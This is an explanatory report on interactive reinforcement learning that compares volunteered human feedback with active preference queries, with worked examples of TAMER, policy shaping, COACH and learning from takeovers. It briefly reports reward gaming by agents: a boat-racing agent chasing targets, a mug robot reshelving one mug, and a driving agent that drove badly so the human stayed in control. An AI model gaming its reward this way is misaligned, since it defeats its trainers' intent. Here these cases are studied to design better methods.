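# Passive human feedback versus active preference queries in interactive reinforcement learning

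## Two ways a person can take part in an agent's training

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person helps to train a program while it practises a task. The person can watch the program work and comment whenever they see fit, or do something else until the program sends them a question, usually about which of two recorded attempts was better. These two methods make different demands on the person's time and give the program different information to learn from.

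The basic vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no person in the room. Take a robot arm whose job is to sort cups onto kitchen shelves. The *agent* is the program that controls the arm. The *state* is whatever bears on its next decision: where the cups stand, which shelf has room, what the gripper holds. An *action* is one thing the agent can do from there, such as closing the gripper. A *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training means changing the policy. A *reward* is a number that arrives after an action, say +1 when a mug lands on the mug shelf and −1 when one breaks. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

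$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The rule that assigns an agent's rewards is hard to write well. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, mention a boat-racing agent that kept hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets earned more reward. Similarly, a robot that gets +1 for each mug it shelves could score very well by repeatedly taking down and reshelving the same mug. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person whose judgement supplements or replaces the written reward. An early example was Cobot, a software agent from the early 2000s whose reward function came from many users together.

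Suppose the cup robot has a teacher who is also washing dishes and must turn away from the sink to see it. The teacher can give *volunteered feedback* at moments they choose while the robot works, or *queried feedback* when the system asks about a case it has chosen. Either kind can be *evaluative*, meaning that it judges a single piece of behaviour ("good", "bad", or a number). A *preference query* instead asks which of two or more pieces of behaviour is better, and the answers can train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly a person would rate a behaviour. The teacher can also stop the robot or take over its controls, which is called an *intervention*.

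### What "passive" and "active" refer to

Much of the literature calls one arrangement passive and the other active, but researchers disagree about which is which. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) train agents, mostly to drive, with a person at the controls. Their "active" human takes over at will and shows the agent what to do, and their algorithm, proxy value propagation, learns from those takeovers. Their meaning of "passive" is less clear. In the introduction, they count preference feedback as passive because the person does not give feedback or intervene in real time while the agent collects its data. In the related-work section, they discuss preference learning under a separate heading and contrast passive involvement with it. There, the passive group consists of people who flag single actions as right or wrong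 and people who demonstrate an action when the agent requests one.

In studies of how people teach robots, the same words, "passive" and "active", describe the learner. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple figures, such as a house, made of coloured paper shapes. They call Simon a passive learner when the teacher picks and labels every example, and an active learner when Simon picks examples and asks for the labels. By that standard, the driver who grabs the wheel at will is teaching a passive learner. In a table of earlier systems, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi similarly list the initiative as "passive" for a bowling-game agent that Warnell and colleagues trained with scores a person gave it, and as "active" for a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues that asks people to compare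 clips.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "passive" in yet another way. It calls a person's involvement passive if they observe behaviour and active if they generate it, so verdicts and comparisons both count as passive no matter who started the exchange. Answering a requested comparison is therefore passive in this survey and in Peng and colleagues' introduction, but for Cakmak and colleagues it is a sign that the learner is active. "Active" in a paper's title may therefore describe either the person or the machine.

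Some authors use terms that avoid the problem. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, write of human-initiated, computer-initiated and mixed-initiative training. For takeovers, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, distinguish "human-gated" methods, where the person decides when to step in, from "robot-gated" ones, where the robot asks the person to step in. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use the same terms and class proxy value propagation as human-gated, although two of the three also worked on the paper that called the method "active". In this report, "passive" and "active" describe the learner. "Passive human feedback" means volunteered feedback, because the machine waits for whatever the person offers, and an "active preference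 query" is queried feedback in the form of a comparison.

### Who controls the sample

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension, engagement, is whether feedback is *proactive*, meaning the person decides to comment on a particular state or action, or *reactive*, meaning the person answers a query. A crowd worker who labels whatever samples appear on the screen is giving reactive feedback.

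Metz and colleagues also put the difference formally. Write $c$ for the case a person judges. Then

$$c \sim \begin{cases} T & \text{(reactive)} \\ T_H \neq T & \text{(proactive)} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is a probability distribution over cases. The system knows $T$ because it does the sampling. It may sample at random or use a *query selection* rule, such as favouring the cases where its predictions are least certain. $T_H$ is the person's distribution, which the system does not know. It depends on what the person happens to see and finds worth mentioning.

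Suppose the robot shelves 100 cups and places 10 of them badly. If the system asks the teacher about 20 cups at random, about two of the answers should be "bad", which gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. If it asks mostly about doubtful placements, more of the answers will be "bad", but the system can weight them to compensate because it chose how strongly to favour those cups (provided every cup had some chance of selection). Now suppose the teacher instead comments freely while at the sink, turning round now and then at a clatter, and makes five comments, four of them about bad placements. A learner that treated those comments as a random sample would estimate its failure rate at 80% instead of 10%.

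The skew in $T_H$ is also informative. Metz and colleagues suggest that the cases people pick could help a system model what they care about. For example, a teacher who comments on every wine glass and never on a saucer probably cares more about the glasses, which a system would learn only slowly from a random sample of verdicts.

Silence also means different things in the two arrangements. Under queries, a cup without a label is usually just one the system did not ask about. When people volunteer feedback, silence might mean approval, and Peng and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour matches human preferences if the person does not intervene. That seems reasonable for somebody with a hand on the wheel, but not for somebody at the sink who may never have seen the cup. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues,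 2021) describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which telling trainers that the agent would take silence as positive, or as negative, changed what they meant by it. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence to match.

### Initiative, form and timing

*Initiative* is the question of who decides that feedback happens now and on this case. It is separate from the form of the feedback, and Metz and colleagues accordingly give single judgements versus comparisons a dimension of its own. It is also separate from timing, that is, whether the feedback comes during the behaviour or afterwards. All three can vary in the kitchen:

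| What happens | Initiative | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher presses "good" as a cup lands | Teacher | Evaluative | During |
| The robot pauses over a cup and asks "good or bad?" | Robot | Evaluative | During |
| In the evening, the robot shows one clip and asks "good or bad?" | Robot | Evaluative | Afterwards |
| In the evening, the robot shows two clips and asks which is better | Robot | Comparison | Afterwards |
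| The teacher points at two half-filled shelves and says the left one is neater | Teacher | Comparison | During |
| The teacher scrolls through the day's recording and marks the bad placements | Teacher | Evaluative | Afterwards |

(Marking up a recording leaves the initiative with the teacher, but it is not volunteered feedback in the strict sense, since the robot has stopped working.)

The literature usually contrasts pressing a button while the agent works with comparing two clips later, but these methods differ in several ways at once. If a robot trained on comparisons turns out better than one trained on button presses, the reason could equally be that it chose its own cases, that people compare more consistently than they score, or that the person comparing clips had time to think. An experiment that compares only these two methods cannot separate these explanations.

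Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed data from 44 people who sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance from others. Everyone used the same pop-up with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. One group opened it whenever they liked, while for the other it appeared at every third crate delivered to the conveyor belt. Both groups gave feedback during the work, so the main difference was who initiated it. However, the scheduled prompt always coincided with a completed delivery, which Coroiu and colleagues suspect may have nudged people towards a positive answer. The schedule also shows that queries can follow a fixed rule without being chosen to be informative.

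### Some hard cases

A chat assistant may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply. A click is volunteered feedback because the user decides which replies to rate, even though the system always offers the buttons. The click arrives just after the reply, but the agent still counts as being at work because the conversation is still going on. Metz and colleagues add that the system should take into account how often a given user clicks. A rating from someone who rarely clicks probably reflects a very good or very bad reply, which is not true of a rating that the system asked for directly.

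If the assistant instead picks one reply and asks in a pop-up box whether it helped, the feedback is queried, even if the box uses the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If people can close the box, the system still knows which replies it asked about, but only some people choose to answer, so the sample that reaches the learner no longer follows $T$.

In Peng and colleagues' set-up, the person holds down a button to take control and drives for as long as they see fit, while the system records both their action and the one the agent would have taken. The person alone decides when to step in, so takeovers are volunteered feedback. A takeover gives more information than a verdict, because it implies that the agent was doing badly and also demonstrates what to do instead. If an agent learns quickly from takeovers, the demonstrations may be the main reason, so the result is only weak evidence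 about how well agents learn from "good" and "bad" buttons.

The same takeover becomes queried feedback if the car requests it. In Cai and colleagues' method, the system learns to estimate where a person would step in and requests help when the estimate passes a threshold. It returns control to the agent once the person's actions are close enough to the agent's, so the system decides both when the takeover starts and when it ends. Peng and colleagues object to such arrangements on safety grounds, because somebody inside a self-driving car is at risk if they do not have full control and the car behaves unpredictably.

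Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a scheme by Amir and colleagues for a learner with a limited budget of advice. The learner first judges whether it needs help in its current state and, if so, asks the teacher to look. The teacher, which was another program in that work, then decides whether to advise. In the kitchen, the robot beeps and the teacher turns round, but may go back to the dishes without saying anything. The two share the initiative, because the robot proposes the cases and the teacher picks from them.

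Cakmak and colleagues built roughly the reverse into one of Simon's teaching modes. Simon asks a question only when the teacher invites one, but Simon picks the example. Initiative therefore involves two decisions, when to ask and which example to ask about, and different parties can make them. Such arrangements are usually called "mixed initiative". The term also covers the learner in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), which receives examples from its teacher whether or not it asks. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that such a learner has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

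### What teaching costs, and what counts as fast

*Burden* is what teaching costs the person. It has four components, and a design that cuts one of them can easily raise another.

- Watching: the time the teacher spends looking at the agent, whether or not they end up commenting.
- Labels: the number of judgements, and the time each one takes. Coroiu and colleagues measured the average seconds per prompt.
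- Interruptions: the number of times the teacher has to leave another task and find their way back to it.
- Mental effort: how demanding the judgements are. Coroiu and colleagues used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task.

For robots that request takeovers, *LazyDAgger* (2021) proposed switches between robot and human control as a measure of burden, and Hoque and colleagues use a formula that builds on them:

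$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

$C$ is the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, $I$ is the expected number of actions the teacher takes per intervention, and $L$ is the number of time steps lost in switching over and back. If each switch takes 10 steps, twelve requests for 5 actions each give a burden of $12 \times (10 + 5) = 180$, while four requests for 15 actions each give $4 \times (10 + 15) = 100$. The teacher performs 60 actions either way, but the burden is nearly twice as large with twelve requests.

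The formula for $B$ has no term for watching the robots. This matters little when comparing robots that all request help, since the teacher need not watch any of them. But $B$ would be quite misleading for comparing those robots with a human-gated method, where the person might step in only twice in a day but still have to watch all day to know when. Hoque and colleagues regard that constant monitoring as a significant burden, and especially impractical when a few people supervise many robots.

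Learning speed needs similar care, because there are two common ways to measure it. Speed *per label* measures how good the agent is after a given number of human judgements. Researchers in active learning, where the learner selects the cases that people label, often report gains this way. Speed *per environment step* measures how good the agent is after a given amount of practice. Peng and colleagues plot their results this way, counting every step that the agent and the human take together during training.

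The two measures can rank the same pair of methods in opposite orders. For example, one cup robot might become competent after 2,000 placements and 400 volunteered button presses, and another after 10,000 placements and 150 answered comparisons. The robot that asks for comparisons learns faster per label, but the one that takes volunteered feedback learns five times faster per step, which matters if practice wears out the arm or breaks cups.

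Neither figure measures the burden on the teacher. If each placement takes six seconds and the first teacher watched them all, that teacher spent 3 hours and 20 minutes. At ten seconds a comparison, the second spent 25 minutes. The gap would shrink if the first teacher only glanced over now and then, or if the comparisons were hard. Zhang and colleagues note that learning from comparisons can need feedback amounting to as little as 1% of the agent's actions, but that watching two clips and choosing between them may take more time or thought than giving a single verdict.

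## Learning from feedback that people volunteer while the agent acts

Pressing a "good" button takes the teacher almost no effort, but the press can be hard for an agent to learn from. The agent has often moved on to another action by the time the press arrives. The teacher may mean that the action was right, or only that it was better than what the agent usually does. Many steps get no press at all, for reasons the agent cannot observe. The main algorithms for volunteered feedback differ mostly in how they handle these problems.

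### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER uses no written reward. It assumes that the teacher has some function $H(s,a)$ in mind that scores each action $a$ in each state $s$, and it builds an estimate $\hat{H}$ by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. At every time step, the agent does the following:

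1. It adds up any feedback $h$ that has arrived since the last step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with what $\hat{H}$ predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Suppose the cup robot predicts a score of 0.2 for putting a mug on the mug shelf, and the teacher presses +1. The error is 0.8. If the model corrects a tenth of each error, its prediction for that placement rises to 0.28.

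Step 3 is greedy, meaning that the agent maximises the feedback it expects immediately and ignores any that might come later. This would be a bad idea in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an action can look fine at first and cause trouble much later. But Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher has already considered the consequences. Someone who sees the robot put a large bowl where the plates should go can press "bad" immediately, whereas a written reward function might penalise the mistake only when the plates don't fit. The agent therefore gets a direct label on its recent behaviour and has much less to work out for itself.

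Choosing actions greedily also gave enough exploration in Knox and Stone's experiments. Each "bad" lowers the score of the agent's top-scoring action until another action overtakes it, so the teacher in effect steers what the agent tries next. This fails when the teacher does not know about a better action. If the robot could carry two mugs at once but the teacher never thought of it, a greedy agent that is praised for carrying one may never try carrying two.

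The delay problem remains. People need at least 0.2 seconds or so to react, and an agent may act several times a second. Knox and Stone handle this by assuming a probability density $f$ for the teacher's reaction delay. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the teacher was reacting to that step:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

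One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb out. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, since nobody could have reacted to it yet. The step before it overlaps 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window and gets 25% of the credit. The two before that get 37.5% each. The model then compares the press with its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps.

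Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. The best unaided learner in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. However, unaided methods that ran for thousands of games ended up far better, with the best clearing over 586,000 lines a game. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play any further. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents outperformed a well-tuned conventional learner for roughly the first five episodes, and then the learner caught up. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that learner.

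So a person's feedback can save a lot of early practice. But because the competitors had no teacher, these results don't show whether a system that asked questions would have saved more or less.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model, a weighted sum of features that the designers had picked by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from raw images. The task was the Atari game Bowling, where the input is the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers.

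A network that size has far too many parameters to learn from a few hundred button presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained its first layers beforehand, without human input, to compress frames from random play into 100 numbers. They also stored each piece of feedback with the actions it might refer to. The program made an extra update from these stored examples every 10 steps, while people gave feedback about once every 25 steps.

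Credit assignment changed too. Deep TAMER does not compare a press with its prediction for a mixture of recent steps. It fits each recent step to the press separately, with a weight $w$ that depends on the delay:

$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Warnell and colleagues used a much wider window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 frames a second, a single "good" labels about 76 frames, most of which the teacher probably did not have in mind. This can still work if irrelevant actions occur near both "good" and "bad" presses, so that their labels roughly cancel over a session.

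Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes, and six of the nine people ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents made no progress. This is decent evidence that the network and the reuse of feedback made the difference, although the experiment does not separate their effects.

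Warnell and colleagues contrast their method with the 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare clips. That system needed around 10 million steps of simulated practice while people made the comparisons, whereas 15 minutes of Bowling is about 18,000 steps. Warnell and colleagues did not run both systems on the same task, and their contrast concerns learning speed per environment step. The Bowling trainers gave around 1,000 pieces of feedback in 15 minutes, or more than one a second, a pace nobody could keep up for long or while doing chores.

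### Policy shaping: treating feedback as votes

Human feedback can mislead an agent that treats it as a reward to collect. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues added simulated praise to the programmed reward in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and found that the agent could get stuck in loops when feedback was rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost arrived. They instead treat each "right" or "wrong" as a vote on whether the action was correct.

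The method needs one number from the designer, $C$, which is the probability that any given verdict is correct. If $d$ is the number of positive verdicts on an action in a given state minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

This is Bayes' rule with a starting belief of 0.5 that the action is good. If the action is good, each verdict is positive with probability $C$ and negative with probability $1-C$. If it is bad, these probabilities swap. Each positive verdict cancels a negative one, so only the difference $d$ between their counts matters.

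With $C = 0.9$, one "right" gives a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.90$. A second raises it to $0.81/(0.81+0.01) \approx 0.988$. An action with no verdicts, or with one of each, stays at 0.5. When $C = 0.5$, the teacher is guessing, and the formula returns 0.5 whatever the verdicts are.

The agent also learns from its own experience, and it combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Say there are two actions, and the agent's experience so far favours the second, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The teacher has praised the first action once and never commented on the second:

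$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.27}{0.62} \approx 0.44$$

The praise raises the first action's probability from 0.30 to 0.44, so the second action is still more likely. Even a hundred praises would only bring the first close to $0.3/(0.3+0.35) \approx 0.46$, because the second action would still have its neutral 0.5. Adding a single "wrong" for the second action instead would raise the first to 0.79.

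That calculation follows the version in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). Griffith and colleagues instead assume that each state has exactly one right action, so praise for one action counts against all the others. Under that assumption, the single piece of praise is enough to reach 0.79. The stronger assumption lets the agent learn more from each press, but it is wrong whenever two actions are equally good.

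When the simulated teacher was right 80% of the time but the agent set $C$ to 55%, the agent learned little faster than it did without a teacher. Setting $C$ to 100% sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent.

Cederborg and colleagues then tested the method with 26 human teachers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, which removed the delay problem. They compared the human feedback with that of a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy, and trained new agents on each set of verdicts. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning:

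| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. The probable explanation is that the simulated teacher marked every departure from its own strategy as a mistake, while people accepted several ways of winning. This suggests that experiments with simulated teachers can underestimate how useful human feedback is, at least when the simulated teacher accepts only one strategy. However, the human teachers were judging recordings, so although they chose which moves to comment on, they could not react as the agent improved.

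### COACH: feedback that depends on how good the agent already is

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback whenever it happens. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by having people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In its first two attempts, it was either bad (walked straight through the green), alright (avoided the green but took a detour) or good (took the shortest safe path). In the third attempt, the dog took the detour regardless of its earlier behaviour.

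The first step of that third attempt was therefore the same for everyone, and people rated it on a slider from −50 to 50. Those who had been watching a bad dog gave it an average of +9.8. Those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8. The sign of the feedback depended on what the dog had been doing before. (People rated every single step in this study, so it is evidence about what feedback means and not about when people choose to give it.)

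MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$. The advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

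Suppose an agent can take one of three routes, worth 2, 6 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst one, $V \approx 2$, so the middle route has an advantage of +4 and earns praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best route, $V \approx 10$, and the middle route has an advantage of −4. The best route's advantage has also dropped to about zero, which fits with a teacher who stops praising a behavior once it has become a habit.

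Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the teacher's feedback $f$ directly to change the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy and $\alpha$ for the size of the update. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback changes nothing. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ stops common actions from dominating just because they come up more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. Real teachers can only approximate the advantage, because they have to guess the agent's policy from its behavior.

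To account for delays in feedback, COACH credits each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, with less credit going to the actions before it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, using a shift of six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer could also choose how far back a reward reached by giving either an ordinary +1, whose credit halved roughly every half second, or a special +4, whose credit took nearly four minutes to halve. A single +4 could therefore reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

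With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and kept forgetting earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case that shows why. They first taught the robot to stay still near a ball with a burst of rapid rewards, which TAMER added into one large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but when they rewarded it once for staying, it drove off. To use made-up numbers, if TAMER has learned a score of 5 for staying and 3 for driving, it treats a single +1 as evidence that staying is worth only 1. It lowers its estimate for staying, and once that falls below 3, the robot drives. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

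That failure is a real flaw in treating feedback as a fixed score, and it should be most common with teachers who praise less as the agent improves. The robot comparison is weaker evidence because its only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who used teaching strategies that COACH was built to exploit.

### What silence means

TAMER and COACH don't update the agent when the teacher gives no feedback. Knox and Stone ignore silence because the teacher may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. This is cautious, but it loses information if the teacher stays silent for consistent reasons. For example, many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong.

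Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turned this into a probability model. Let $\mu^+$ be the probability that the trainer says nothing after an action they consider right, $\mu^-$ the same for an action they consider wrong, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that they misjudge the action. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

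$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Take a trainer who never misjudges, praises 20% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones. Silence follows 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. If the agent starts out thinking that its action is as likely to be right as wrong, then after a silence its belief should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

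If a trainer instead praises 80% of right actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, silence lowers the belief that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.2. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, silence carries no information.

All of this assumes that the trainer saw the action. Suppose the first trainer watches only half the steps, and that which half has nothing to do with how the agent behaves. Every unwatched step is silent. Silence now follows $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 90\%$ of right actions and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of wrong ones, and the belief should rise only to $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$. The error grows when silences accumulate:

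| Share of steps the trainer watches | Justified belief after one silence | After three silences on the same action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that assumes the trainer is paying full attention would reach 0.98 after three silences in every row. If the trainer has left the room, the agent will become almost certain that whatever it is doing is right.

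An agent can partly protect itself by estimating the silence rates instead of assuming them. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, estimates them from how often the trainer was silent after actions whose correctness it can already tell from explicit feedback. Steady inattention should do little harm, because it shows up as higher silence rates (90% and 60% in the example). A change in attention partway through a session is harder to handle, because the algorithm treats the rates as fixed. Such changes are likely, since people tend to give less feedback as training goes on.

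Loftin and colleagues tested both of their algorithms online with university students and amateur dog trainers, who taught an animated dog to chase rats that approached from twelve different points. The first study compared the simpler algorithm, SABL, with two methods that treat feedback as a number. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as a reward of zero, as the chat agent Cobot did. The dog learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions with SABL, against 17% and 19% with the other two. SABL ran with both silence rates set to 10%, which makes silence uninformative. Its lead must therefore come from treating feedback as evidence about which action is right instead of as a quantity to average, and not from modelling silence.

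The second study is the better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL, which differ mainly in whether they learn from silence. I-SABL reached perfect performance in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the task right, and I-SABL did better only at the end. This may be because the agent needs a fair amount of explicit feedback before it can tell what a trainer's silence means. Only 26 people completed training in this study, many of them dog trainers, who were more likely than others to reward without punishing. The benefit of learning from silence could well be smaller with trainers who comment on nearly everything.

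People differed in when they gave feedback. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a longer account of the same work, sorts 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. In 125 sessions, trainers mostly rewarded right actions and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 they responded to both, in 6 they mostly punished, and in 3 they rarely gave feedback. Across the 227 sessions, silence was therefore a sign of a mistake much more often than of approval.

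By contrast, Cederborg and colleagues found that Pac-Man agents learned fastest when they interpreted a teacher's silence as "good". Teachers were silent on about 30% of moves. The result held even for teachers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This does not fit Zhang and colleagues' summary of the experiment, in which the agent had to interpret silence the way the teachers had been told it would.

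Reading silence as approval helped in the Pac-Man study partly because most of the recorded moves were fairly sensible, regardless of what the teachers meant by their silence. Cederborg and colleagues checked this without a teacher by labelling every recorded move "good" and then every move "bad", and the all-good labels worked significantly better. The two sets of studies give no reason to pick a universal meaning for silence. An agent would do better to estimate its meaning for each teacher, starting from a guess about how often the agent's own actions are right.

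A person who presses no buttons may still react in other ways. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn from the way people naturally teach, gives the example of someone who takes an object from a robot and sets it aside. This suggests that it was the wrong object to hand over at that moment. Facial expressions and gestures can give similar hints. The agent has to interpret these reactions, but they take no extra effort from the teacher.

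### Learning from takeovers

Silence is easier to read when the teacher has a hand on the wheel, and Peng and colleagues build on this in proxy value propagation. For each step of a takeover, their method trains a value function $Q$, which scores actions in each state, to give the human's action $a_h$ a value of +1 and the agent's intended action $a_n$ a value of −1 by minimising

$$\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

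Most steps involve no takeover and get no label. To reach them, Peng and colleagues use a standard technique called temporal-difference learning, with the reward left out. It pulls the value of each action towards the value of the best action available in the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the car drifts towards a parked van and the person takes over and steers left, steering left in that state gets a value near 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the action that led there moves towards 0.9, the one before it towards 0.81, and so on. The agent comes to prefer paths that lead to situations where a person has shown it what to do. Because the rule uses only the value of the best next action, the −1 does not spread to earlier actions in the same way. It mainly lowers the value of the rejected action and of others that the network treats as similar.

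Takeovers cannot simply be converted into a reward of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the agent's rejected ones, because the rejected actions are never carried out. The system has no record of what they would have led to, which the usual learning rule needs, so only the +1 can be used. Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, for which they give no figures, and found that the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always be in control. Rewards add up over time, so the agent collects more the longer the person drives, and the surest way to keep them driving is to drive badly. A value label avoids this because it is a fixed target that does not grow with the length of the takeover, and it marks the action that provoked the takeover as bad.

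Peng and colleagues compared their method with three others that learn from takeovers. HG-DAgger imitates the human's actions and discards the agent's own data, IWR gives extra weight to the takeovers, and HACO also learns a value function but does not keep its values within bounds. They also included SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a written reward and no human. These are the results in a driving simulator called MetaDrive, with a keyboard as the controls:

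| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total training steps | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| The same, without spreading values | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 82% |

The second row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of spreading values to unlabelled steps. Without this, success falls from 86% to 22%, with about the same amount of human driving. So the labels are not enough by themselves, and the agent's uneventful driving is useful data. SAC nearly matches the final result, but it practised 25 times as much and crashed about 2,760 times during training, compared with 77.

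The reduction in human effort is less consistent. In a second simulator, CARLA, proxy value propagation again had the highest success rate (73%, against 60% for IWR), but the person drove for 6,600 steps, compared with 5,700 for IWR and 4,800 for HACO. Steps driven also understate the effort, because the person has to watch closely the rest of the time. MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second, so 40,000 steps take a little over an hour, of which the person drives for about 24 minutes.

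The watching matters for safety as well as for learning. Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often undesired actions occur during training, with later ones counting for less:

$$\frac{\kappa + \varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

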